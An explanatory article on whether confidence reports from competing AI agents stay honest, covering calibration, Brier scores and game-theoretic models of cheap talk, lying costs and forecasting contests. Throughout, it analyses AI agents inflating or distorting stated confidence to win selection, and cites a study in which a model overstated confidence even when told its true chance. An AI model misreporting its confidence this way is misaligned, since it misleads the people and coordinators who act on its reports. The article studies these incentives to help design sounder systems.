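# Whether confidence reports between competing AI agents stay honest

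## Confidence reports and the ways they can mislead

A confidence report is an AI agent's statement of how likely its answer or work is to be right. It can be a number ("0.8", "80% sure") or a phrase ("fairly certain"). The agents are mostly programs that run on large language models, work through a task in several steps and pass the result to a person or another program. Developers often put several agents on one job and then need a way to choose whose work to use. Confidence reports are a natural guide because they come with the answers and take almost no effort to request. But they are also easy to distort when an agent stands to gain from reporting high confidence.

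Suppose that a company's database has slowed down and six agents look for the cause. Each submits a diagnosis with a confidence figure, and a coordinating program sends the two diagnoses with the highest figures on for closer work. The other four go nowhere. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, ran an arrangement of this kind on 50 faults in PostgreSQL, a common database system. They illustrate its weak point with a case in which one agent inflates its report, meaning that it states more confidence than it has, and takes another agent's place. (An agent that states less confidence than it has deflates its report.)

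In communication theory terms, each agent is a sender, and whoever acts on its report is a receiver. A receiver that ranks or combines reports from several agents is an aggregator. In the system described in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an upstream agent passes on its answer with a probability attached, and a downstream agent either builds on the answer or searches again. *COOPA* (2026), a system for operations research problems, generates several mathematical formulations of a problem and chooses among them using the model's own confidence scores. In both systems, a program acts on the number before any person sees it. Fan and colleagues say this makes accuracy more important between agents than between an agent and a human user, because a figure that is wrong in one direction can push later decisions the same way.

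### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence level. An agent that reports 0.8 on 50 tasks is calibrated at that level if 40 of its answers are right. If only 30 are right, it is overconfident by 0.2. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the reports into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of reports. If the overconfident agent also reports 0.6 on another 50 tasks and gets 25 right, its gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so its calibration error is 0.15.

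Discrimination is how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an agent gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two right answers and 0.7 and 0.5 to two wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75. Adding 0.05 to all four figures leaves the AUROC the same because only their order counts, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

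An agent's confidence reports can be well calibrated without distinguishing good answers from bad ones, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 on every task has a calibration error of zero, but its reports are the same for good and bad answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to warn against relying on calibration alone.

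The Brier score responds to both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A report of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while a report of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. If an agent's true chance of being right is *p* and it reports *r*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *p*. An agent with a 0.6 chance of being right therefore expects 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.28 if it reports 0.8. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true belief. The property holds only if the score is all the agent cares about.

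A model's confidence reports can have a poor Brier score even when their AUROC is fairly good. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's estimates of its chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 0.617, but the model solved only nine of the problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for reporting 0.5 every time, yet its AUROC was 0.714. It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 0.80 and 0.89, and two of the 42 it rated between 0.50 and 0.59. A coordinator that took the estimates at face value would have expected about 54 solutions, but it would have done fairly well if it had used them only to decide which problems to try first.

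Models differ a good deal in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, reports Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Misjudgment, misreporting and drift

Suppose a coordinator finds that when an agent reports 0.9 confidence, it is right only 60% of the time. The agent may misjudge itself and expect to be right nine times in ten. It may know that its chance is 0.6 and report 0.9 because high figures win. Or it may be following the agents around it, which all now use 0.9 to mean what 0.6 once meant. The record of reports and outcomes can be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better self-assessment helps with misjudgment but not with deliberate misreporting, which is a matter of incentives. If the meaning of 0.9 has shifted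 for all the agents, the coordinator may only need to keep its reading of the scale up to date.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish misjudgment from misreporting by using one symbol for the agent's private belief and another for the figure it submits. An experimenter can also separate the two by telling the agent its true chance, so that it has nothing to misjudge. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model still overstated its confidence under those conditions.

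Drift also occurs in human institutions. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, mention inflated grades and overly positive recommendation letters, which experienced readers discount. Among language models, the scale often varies from the start. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, observes that a model claiming 90% may be less reliable than one claiming 70%, and that the same model's figures can mean different things for different types of question. Armstrong's coordinator keeps a track record for each model and rescales its reports. If a model's reports average 0.90 in some range and its accuracy there is 0.60, the coordinator multiplies its next report by about 0.67, so 0.90 becomes 0.60. This method assumes that the models do not respond to the correction. A model with information about the discount and a goal of winning could report higher confidence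 to offset it.

### Inflation that a receiver can undo

Whether inflated confidence does lasting harm depends on how the agent inflates it. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks and knows which is which. Its chance of being right is 0.6 on hard tasks and 0.8 on easy ones. It could report those figures, raise them to 0.8 and 0.9 respectively, or report 0.9 every time. The table compares these three rules and a fourth, which is to always report 0.7, the agent's overall accuracy. The corrected Brier score is the best score a receiver can get if it knows the agent's rule and replaces each report with the accuracy that report implies under the rule.

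| Report on hard / easy tasks | Calibration error | Brier score | Corrected Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.8 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

A receiver that knows the 0.8 / 0.9 rule can read 0.8 as 0.6 and 0.9 as 0.8, so it loses no information. If an agent always reports 0.9, the receiver can recover only the average, 0.7. Using one report for different situations is called pooling, and the receiver cannot undo it by correcting the reports afterward.

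This loss leads to worse decisions. Suppose the receiver has a fallback that is right 70% of the time. If it can tell the tasks apart, it uses the fallback on hard tasks and the agent on easy ones, and 75% of its answers are right. With pooled reports, it gets 70% right whether it uses the agent or the fallback. A receiver that takes reports at face value also gets 70% right with the agent that inflates by a fixed rule, because the agent reports 0.8 on hard tasks and the receiver therefore doesn't use the fallback. Recoverable inflation is thus harmless only if the receiver knows about it.

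Arghal and colleagues studied a language model that reports its confidence to a user, who then decides whether to delegate a task. They calculated that the model's misreporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the report altogether, and a user who understood how the model reported could recover only the other 29%.

In the model of Kartik and colleagues, the sender exaggerates, sophisticated receivers fully recover the truth, and credulous ones are deceived. This result requires a scale with no upper end, but probabilities stop at 1. An agent that reports 0.95 when its chance of being right is 0.8 has little room to report higher confidence in its better answers. In a separate model where lying is penalized, Kartik finds that senders exaggerate and that some with different information always send the same highest messages. Even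 below the upper limit, inflation causes problems if it differs between agents. If 0.8 means 0.6 from one agent and 0.8 from another, an aggregator has to know which agent sent it to interpret it.

An agent can be honest in two senses. It is literally honest if the figure it states is the probability it believes. It is informatively honest if it gives different reports for different beliefs, following a rule that the receiver can know and use to work out the belief from the report. The 0.8 / 0.9 agent is informatively honest but not literally honest. An agent that describes every answer as "more likely right than not" may be telling the literal truth each time while conveying almost nothing. Calibration doesn't prove either kind of honesty, since the agent that always says 0.7 is calibrated on average but misstates its belief on every task.

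Economics has a similar distinction. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie by comparing a message's accepted meaning with what the sender believes, and deception by the beliefs that the message produces in the receiver. An agent that misjudges itself in good faith does not lie under this definition, and a lie that the receiver fully anticipates can still convey information. A forum post, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, discusses whether a false signal still counts as deceptive when everybody already allows for it. In the post's example, honest and dishonest senders give the same signal, so the receiver is no longer misled but learns nothing. Informative honesty is enough for a coordinator with long records on each agent, but a newcomer without records, or a person who reads "90% sure" and believes it, also depends on literal honesty.

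### Conventions, cheap talk and equilibrium

A receiver can learn from a figure such as 0.9 only if both sides take it to mean roughly the same thing. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such shared meanings in 1969. *Convention for One* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which the world is in one of two states and only the sender can see which. The sender gives one of two signals, and the receiver picks one of two acts. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either state, as long as both players use the same assignment.

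Lewis counts a regularity as a convention if everyone follows it, expects others to follow it and prefers that everyone does, and if a different regularity could have done the same job. A signaling convention for confidence reports is the shared rule that links each figure to what it stands for, such as how often claims reported as "90% sure" turn out to be right.

Lewis's definition of convention also requires everyone to have roughly the same preferences over outcomes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). Competing agents do not easily meet this condition, because each would like the others to report accurately, so that high confidence figures are still believed, but would gain from overstating its own confidence.

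Confidence reports are normally cheap talk, meaning that they take no effort or resources to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked when they arrive. A costly signal, by contrast, takes enough effort or resources to deter imitators, as when an able worker gets an education that a less able one would not find worth the effort. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to show that cheap talk can still be credible. A firm wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, and it thinks the two ability levels equally likely. If Sally wants the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her.

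That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. If the firm believed her, a low-ability Sally would raise her payoff from 1 to 2 by claiming high ability, so truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium. Both types make the same claim, so the firm ignores it and gives Sally the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to the firm on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. A high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have got if the firm could believe her, because a low-ability Sally would make the same claim.

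Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium when reports carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when the players' interests coincide, because a sender gains nothing from giving informative reports to a receiver that ignores them. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

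### What the agents compete for

An agent's incentive to inflate its reported confidence depends on what it can gain. In competition for selection, only the selected agents receive the selection benefit, and they receive it whether or not their answers are right. If three agents with true chances of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66 of being right compete for two places, and the first two report honestly, the third can gain the whole benefit by reporting 0.69. If its true chance were further from the cutoff, exaggerating by 0.03 would gain it nothing.

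When agents compete for a shared resource, such as computing time, the amount each receives can vary smoothly with its report. If the coordinator divides the resource in proportion to the three figures, the same lie raises the agent's share from 32.4% to 33.3%. The gain is small, but it always grows with the size of the lie. Competition for rank falls in between. The allocation rule of Zhou and colleagues allows a higher position to be worth more than a lower one, and then every boundary between neighboring positions can work like a small cutoff.

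A contest is zero-sum if one side's gains always equal the other side's losses. When three agents compete for two equally valuable places, the contest is zero-sum if they care about nothing else. A fight over a resource need not be zero-sum. In the game Hawk-Dove, two players compete for an item worth 2 points. They get 1 point each if they share it but only half a point each if they fight, because fighting destroys part of the item's value.

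Rivalry between senders is also distinct from conflict between a sender and its receiver. Agents in a zero-sum contest for places may all still want the coordinator to reach the right answer, which gives the coordinator some reason to listen to them. This common interest weakens as the benefit of being selected grows relative to what an agent gains from being right. At the extreme, where the receiver loses exactly what the sender wins, the receiver has no reason to act on anything the sender wants it to believe.

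## Game theory: a single report between agents whose interests differ

An agent in a pipeline usually shares some of the coordinator's interests but not all of them. It may want more trust than its work deserves and still prefer to be trusted more when it is likely to be right. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this situation. A better-informed sender gives a receiver a report that has no direct effect on either one's payoff, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both.

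In the case of confidence reports, the sender is an agent that knows its true chance of being right, *q*. The receiver knows only that *q* lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After reading the report, the receiver chooses how heavily to rely on the answer, a number *a* on the same scale. The receiver loses (*a* − *q*)², so it wants *a* to equal *q*. The sender loses (*a* − *q* − *b*)², so it wants *a* to equal *q* + *b*. Both sides know *b*, the sender's bias. If *b* = 0.1, an agent with a 0.6 chance of being right wants to be treated as if its chance were 0.7. It doesn't want to be treated as if its chance were 0.9, perhaps because the receiver would then give it work that is too hard. The two interact only once, so the agent has no reputation to protect.

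### Why honest reports unravel

Suppose agents report honestly and the receiver believes them. With *b* = 0.1, an agent at 0.6 can then report 0.7 and get what it wants. A receiver that expects this subtracts 0.1 from every report, so the agent reports 0.8, and so on. The same problem arises under any rule that lets the receiver work out *q* from the report, because an agent at 0.6 could send whatever an agent at 0.7 sends. So no equilibrium reveals *q* exactly, however small the bias.

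This argument requires that agents can exaggerate by small amounts. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT game theory slides, gives an example with four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the bias *b* is 3/16, an agent at 0 gains by claiming to be at 1/4, because the receiver's action then misses the agent's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If *b* is below 1/8, the same lie overshoots the agent's ideal by more than the truth would undershoot it, and agents in all four states can tell the truth. An agent with only a coarse sense of its own ability may therefore be honest under a bias that would lead a better-informed agent to exaggerate. Forcing a well-informed agent to use a coarse scale doesn't have the same effect, because the agent still chooses where to round up.

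### Only intervals get through

Suppose some reports lead the receiver to a lower action and others to a higher one. An agent prefers whichever action is closer to its ideal, *q* + *b*. It therefore sends a report that leads to the lower action if *q* is below the single value at which both actions are equally far from *q* + *b*, and one that leads to the higher action if *q* is above it. The same is true of every pair of actions, so the agents divide the scale into intervals, and a report conveys only which interval *q* is in.

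The bias limits how many intervals there can be. Take three neighboring cutoffs *u* < *v* < *w*. A receiver that knows only the interval chooses its midpoint. An agent exactly at *v* must find the two midpoints equally good:

(*v* + *b*) − (*u* + *v*)/2 = (*v* + *w*)/2 − (*v* + *b*)

This rearranges to *w* − *v* = (*v* − *u*) + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length *x*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nx* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *x* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

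With *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. The lower interval has length 0.3 and the upper one has length 0.7. The receiver chooses 0.15 after the low report and 0.65 after the high one. An agent at the cutoff of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it is indifferent, as required. An agent at 0.29 prefers the low report, and an agent at 0.31 prefers the high one.

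Two intervals are possible only when *b* is below 1/4. At 1/4, the lower interval shrinks to nothing and only babbling is left, with the receiver choosing 0.5 whatever it hears. At that point, even an agent with no chance of being right would be at least as happy to be taken for an average one.

The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column is the receiver's average squared error, which would be zero with full honesty.

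| Bias *b* | Intervals | Top interval | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |

The top interval is always the widest, so the receiver learns least about the most confident agents. Even with a bias of 0.01, the receiver cannot tell an agent with confidence 0.75 from one with confidence 0.99. This is a problem for a coordinator that wants to choose among strong candidates.

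The sender also loses from this. Its average loss is the receiver's error plus *b*². With *b* = 0.1, it would lose 0.01 if it could bind itself to honesty, but it loses about 0.041 in the two-interval equilibrium. It cannot bind itself, because if the receiver believed its promise, the sender would want to exaggerate.

The general theorem covers a wider class of preferences than these squared losses. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and gave a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

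Babbling remains an equilibrium at every bias, so the model alone does not determine how much the agents will communicate. Wolitzky describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. An equilibrium passes if an agent with the lowest possible chance would not gain by revealing itself, an admission that is believable because the sender is known to be biased upward. With *b* = 0.1, an agent at *q* = 0 wants an action of 0.1. Babbling fails the test because it gives the agent 0.5, and the agent would rather reveal itself and get 0. The two-interval equilibrium gives it 0.15, which it prefers to 0. Chen, Kartik and Sobel show that only the most informative equilibrium passes in this example. This gives some reason for optimism about agents that share a language, though it doesn't help when the bias leaves babbling as the only equilibrium.

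Outside such simple examples, a designer may struggle to tell whether listening is worthwhile. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than it would get by ignoring the sender, so no known method answers the question quickly for every large case. They also found that the sender's best equilibrium is easy to compute when the receiver has only two actions, such as accepting or rejecting an answer.

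The model also treats the agent's self-knowledge as fixed. If self-assessment uses computing time, an agent has little reason to learn more than it can credibly pass on. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) analyzes a sender whose research takes effort and is hidden from the receiver. In every equilibrium, the sender communicates everything it knows, because it would not have spent effort on information it meant to withhold. An agent might therefore hide nothing from a coordinator and still give a vague report, because it chose not to learn more.

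Agents that learn by trial and error may not settle into these intervals. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Advantage* that a biased sender that learns this way keeps changing its messages, but the messages stay highly informative.

### Agents that only want to be chosen

An agent with a small *b* dislikes being greatly overrated, but an agent that cares only about being selected doesn't mind how much it is overrated. The receiver therefore ignores its claims, as in the hiring example when Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability.

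Such an agent can still be informative about which of its answers is better. Wolitzky illustrates this with a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The value to the buyer of each good, and of not buying, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The seller knows what the goods are worth to the buyer and wants only to make a sale. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects each good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys two-thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to name the wrong good, because naming either one gives the same chance of a sale.

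By the same logic, an agent that submits two candidate diagnoses and gains equally from either could credibly rank them, even if nobody should believe its claim that both are excellent. But its honesty depends on this indifference. Wolitzky points out that a slight private preference between the options could determine what the agent reports. For instance, it might rank first the diagnosis that takes less work to follow up.

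### A receiver that commits to a rule

The interval result assumes that the receiver chooses its own best action after each report. A coordinating program can instead follow a rule fixed in advance, which changes the agent's incentives.

For biases below 1/2, the best such rule in Wolitzky's account is to let the sender choose any action up to a cap of 1 − *b*. With *b* = 0.1, the coordinator takes reports at face value up to 0.9 and treats anything higher as 0.9. An agent at 0.6 reports 0.7, and the coordinator acts on 0.7. The coordinator is wrong by 0.1 most of the time, but it can tell agents apart over most of the scale. Its average squared error is 0.0087, less than a third of the 0.031 it gets when it tries to outguess the agent. However, it must keep to the rule while knowing that nearly every report is 0.1 too high. If it started to subtract 0.1, the agents would add more, and the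 intervals would return.

A second round of talk helps much less. In a scheme by Krishna and Morgan that Wolitzky works through, the agent first reports whether *q* is above 0.2, then a random draw decides whether it can say more. The risk of being stuck with a vague message makes weak agents more willing to identify themselves. For *b* = 0.1, the receiver's average error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

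### When lying has a cost

The analysis so far has assumed no penalty for a false report. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives several reasons why there might be one: an audit may expose the lie and lead to punishment, falsifying evidence takes work, and experiments suggest that people dislike lying even when they face no penalty for it. Let *m* be the reported figure, and subtract *k*(*m* − *q*)² from the sender's payoff. An honest report then carries no penalty, and doubling the gap between *m* and *q* quadruples the penalty. Subtracting *k* times the agent's Brier score instead creates the same incentive, because the expected Brier score includes the term (*m* − *q*)².

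On a scale with no ends, this cost is enough to restore full information. Suppose the receiver subtracts a fixed amount *c* from every report and acts on *m* − *c*. The sender chooses *m* to minimize

(*m* − *c* − *q* − *b*)² + *k*(*m* − *q*)²

The minimum is where (*m* − *c* − *q* − *b*) + *k*(*m* − *q*) = 0. In equilibrium the receiver's correction is accurate, so *m* = *q* + *c*. Substituting this gives −*b* + *kc* = 0, or *c* = *b*/*k*. Every sender inflates its report by *b*/*k*, the receiver subtracts the same amount, and no information is lost. With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, every sender adds 0.2.

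The sender gains nothing by inflating its report. The receiver acts on *q*, just as it would if everyone were honest, and the sender loses *b*²/*k* for lying. It can't switch to honest reports, because the receiver would still subtract *b*/*k* and mistake it for a weaker agent. A smaller *k* lowers the penalty for a given lie but leaves the sender worse off, because it inflates more. When *k* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the inflation grows from 0.2 to 1 and the loss per report from 0.02 to 0.1.

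Kartik and colleagues solve a version in which the scale has a bottom but no top. A sender at the bottom reports honestly, and inflation rises toward *b*/*k* further up the scale.

### A scale that stops at 100%

Probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how much the most confident agents can inflate their reports. If every agent tried to add 0.2, one at 0.85 would have to report 1.05. Kartik proves that because of this limit, when honest reports carry the smallest penalty, no penalty for lying, however large, can ensure that agents with different confidence levels always send different reports. In the equilibria he studies, agents below some confidence cutoff send distinct, inflated reports, and those above it report the maximum.

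For the quadratic case, Kartik gives the reports below the cutoff by the equation

e^(−*km*/*b*) = 1 − (*k*/*b*)(*m* − *q*)

With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, the cutoff is about 0.76. A receiver should read a report of 0.5 as 0.32 and a report of 0.8 as 0.60. No agent reports between about 0.96 and 1. Every agent above the cutoff reports 1, which the receiver reads as 0.88, the middle of the range from 0.76 to 1. An agent just above the cutoff reports 1 instead of about 0.96 because the larger lie raises the receiver's action from 0.76 to 0.88.

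This is still much better than free talk. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.001, and the remaining errors are all among agents that claim certainty. If *k* rises to 5, agents inflate their reports by only 0.02, and the pool of agents claiming certainty starts at 0.97.

The penalty loses much of its benefit when agents have a strong incentive to exaggerate. With *b* and *k* both at 0.5, only agents whose confidence is below about 0.16 send distinct reports, and the rest claim to be certain. Once *b* is at least *k* + 1/4, every agent reports 1. A penalty that works on an agent with a modest stake in its rating may therefore have no effect on an agent with a large stake.

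In Kartik's model, the size of a lie is the distance between the report and the truth. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) instead measures that distance from an internal reference point that only the sender sees, such as the output of its own valuation model. An AI agent might have a similar reference point in a score it computes for its own answer. Two agents with the same true chance of being correct can then face the smallest penalty for lying at different reports. The reports spread over a continuous range, so the gap below 1 in the last example disappears, but agents may still bunch at the ends of the scale.

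Bertomeu also shows that very small penalties for departing from their anchors can bring senders close to full revelation. Senders exaggerate so much that differences in *q* move their reports far more than the noise in their anchors does. Confidence reports can't be exaggerated this way because probabilities are bounded between 0 and 1. A further result seems more useful for such reports. Making senders stick closely to their anchors can pass on the anchors' errors along with the information, so punishing an agent for departing from its internal score helps only to the extent that the score is good.

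### Receivers who take reports at face value

Some receivers don't correct for inflation. Suppose a share *s* of all receivers believe the report *m* and act on it, while the others work out the truth, *q*, and act on that. Lying again carries no penalty, and the scale has no upper limit. The average response is *sm* + (1 − *s*)*q*. The sender wants this to equal *q* + *b*, so it reports *m* = *q* + *b*/*s*.

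Believers have the same effect as a penalty for lying. They keep reports informative for everyone else, because a sender that exaggerated even more would push believers past the point it wants. But the believers themselves are misled, and the rarer they are, the more each is misled. With *b* = 0.1, reports are 0.2 too high if half the receivers are believers and 1 too high if a tenth are. Kartik and colleagues argue that financial firms may not voluntarily protect clients who believe their reports, which is one argument for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business.

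On a scale that stops at 1, senders facing the two groups of receivers again pool at the top. Kartik shows that a receiver who is a believer with probability *s* has the same effect as a lying cost with *k* = *s*/(1 − *s*), except that the cost is now lowest for the report that would lead a believer to take the sender's ideal action. If the chance of meeting a believer is one in five, *k* is 0.25.

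### Several senders who know the same thing

Competition can also keep senders honest if they have the same information. Suppose two agents both know *q* and each reports it. The receiver acts on the figure if they agree and takes an action that both dislike if they don't. If one agent is honest, the other can only lose by lying, so full honesty is an equilibrium even if the agents have no other reason to avoid lying. Ambrus and Takahashi worked out when a suitable punishment exists. As Wolitzky summarizes their condition, the receiver needs an action for every pair of conflicting reports that it could justify under some belief and that leaves whichever agent lied no better off than if it had been honest.

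This arrangement works only if honest agents never disagree. Battaglini (again in Wolitzky's account) supposed that each sender has a tiny chance of observing a random value instead of the true one. The receiver then has to treat a disagreement as a possible mistake and can no longer draw whatever conclusion would punish the senders. If the senders' biases are large enough, no fully honest equilibrium on a single scale survives this change.

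Battaglini found a more robust method for decisions with two or more dimensions. Suppose a coordinator needs to know how reliable a plan is and how fast it will run. One agent wants the coordinator to overestimate reliability and has no stake in speed, while the other wants the coordinator to overestimate speed and has no stake in reliability. The coordinator asks the first agent only about speed and the second only about reliability. Neither agent gains from lying, and the coordinator learns both quantities from the two reports.

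But this depends on which combinations are possible. Ambrus and Takahashi consider a case in which two quantities cannot add up to more than 1, as with the probabilities of two diagnoses that can't both be right. An agent that wants a high rating for the first diagnosis then also wants a low rating for the second, because that leaves room for the first to be higher. This is close to what happens when a coordinator asks competing agents to rate each other's answers.

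Competition also helps when senders can withhold facts but cannot invent them. Kartik cites Milgrom and Roberts, who justified this assumption in 1986 by pointing to penalties for perjury and false advertising heavy enough that lying is never worthwhile. Under this assumption, even a single sender has trouble hiding anything. If agents could prove their true chance, the best would do so, then the best of those still silent, and so on until only the worst had a reason to stay silent. With rivals, the receiver needs less skill at interpreting silence, because a fact that hurts one sender often helps another. If an agent keeps quiet about a test its code fails, a competitor can report the test and the coordinator can run it.

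Parties disclose less when reporting takes effort. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, they weigh that effort against how much their report would influence the decision, and they typically don't reveal everything. The decision-maker can sometimes do better by barring one party from reporting.

### Why these checks fail for private self-assessments

The methods that compare senders' reports all assume that the senders know the same thing. But a self-assessment is about the chance that the agent's own answer is right, and in the basic case only that agent knows this chance. If three agents report 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for three different answers, all three can be telling the truth, so the coordinator has no contradiction to punish.

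Agents that run on the same language model and see the same evidence may have related chances of success, so a coordinator can partly check one agent's report against another's. But their judgments will still differ for innocent reasons. Punishing every difference would punish honest agents, while tolerating differences would leave room for exaggeration. Wolitzky suggests that partial honesty is the realistic outcome with several senders and notes that theorists have done little work on it.

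Disclosure by rivals works only if someone can check the claim. A coordinator can verify that code passes a test or that a cited log entry exists, but it can't verify "I am 90% sure" when the report arrives. The eventual outcome is only weak evidence. An agent with a 0.6 chance of being right is four times as likely to give a wrong answer as one with a 0.9 chance, but the more reliable agent will still be wrong one time in ten. A rival can expose a concrete error if it finds one. Otherwise, it can only offer its own estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and it gains by making that estimate too low.

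## Game theory: reputation, contests and the direction of distortion

In most of the models so far, the sender wants a higher rating than it deserves, and nobody compares its report with the outcome. But a coordinator often learns later which answers were right. It can then give a prize to the most accurate agent, or adjust how far it trusts each agent next time. These rewards can push reports up, down, or toward the middle of the scale.

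### Contests for the best score

Suppose two agents both believe that an event has probability 0.7, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 0.7, they tie and each has an even chance of the prize. If one reports 0.71 instead, it gets the better score whenever the event happens, so it wins 70% of the time. It loses almost no accuracy, because its expected Brier score rises only from 0.2100 to 0.2101.

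The rival can then report 0.72, and so on up to 1. A report of 1 beats any lower report 70% of the time and ties with another 1, and no other report does better. Both agents therefore claim certainty, and each again has an even chance of winning. Their expected Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always reporting 0.5. The coordinator also loses information, because agents that believe 0.7 and 0.95 send the same report.

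The calculation is the same when each agent reports confidence in its own answer, if the two answers are independent and each has a 0.7 chance of being right. An agent that reports 0.71 against a rival's 0.70 wins whenever its own answer is right. But if both chances are 0.3, an agent does better by reporting 0.29 against a rival's 0.30, and both agents end up reporting 0. A contest for the best score therefore inflates the reports of agents that are probably right and deflates the reports of agents that are probably wrong. Competition for selection, by contrast, rewards only high reports, because the coordinator chooses before it knows the outcome.

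Agents may care about accuracy as well as winning. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) study forecasters who receive a proper score but also want to do better than a rival. They show that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate its reported probabilities toward 0 or 1, and that a decision-maker can adjust the reports to account for this.

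How far agents exaggerate depends on the size of the prize. In the example with two agents at 0.7, suppose that each loses its Brier score and the winner gains 0.1. Overtaking a rival at 0.7 raises an agent's expected prize by 0.02 and barely worsens its expected Brier score, so the agents keep overtaking each other until they reach about 0.9. At that point, staying ahead worsens an agent's expected Brier score by 0.04 compared with reporting 0.7. Winning 70% of the time instead of 30% raises its expected prize by the same amount, so it does equally well by dropping back to 0.7, and reports never settle. With a prize of 0.45 or more, both agents stay at certainty.

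Competition doesn't have to distort reports. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) describes scoring rules that keep truth-telling optimal. They measure each forecaster's payment against the average payment to the others, rather than giving everything to the winner.

### Standing out from a crowd

Large contests also give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes a contest in which very many forecasters estimate the same quantity and the closest one wins. Suppose that agents are estimating how long a job will take, and all of them know that such jobs take 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Each agent also has a private estimate, whose error has a standard deviation of 20. The two sources are equally reliable, so an honest agent with a private estimate of 70 would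 report 60.

If the others are honest, their reports cluster around 50. An agent that moves outward from its best guess of 60 loses little chance of an exact hit at first. Fewer rivals report numbers further out, so it is also less likely to have to share the prize. With these numbers, its best reply is to report the full 70. When everyone exaggerates, the reports spread out and fewer fall near the middle, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate. In equilibrium, the agent reports 62.4.

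In general, let ν be the precision of the shared information (one divided by its variance) and τ the precision of the private estimate. An honest forecaster puts weight τ/(τ + ν) on its private estimate and the rest on the common expectation. In the contest, the weight is

(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

which is always larger. In the example it is 0.618 instead of 0.5.

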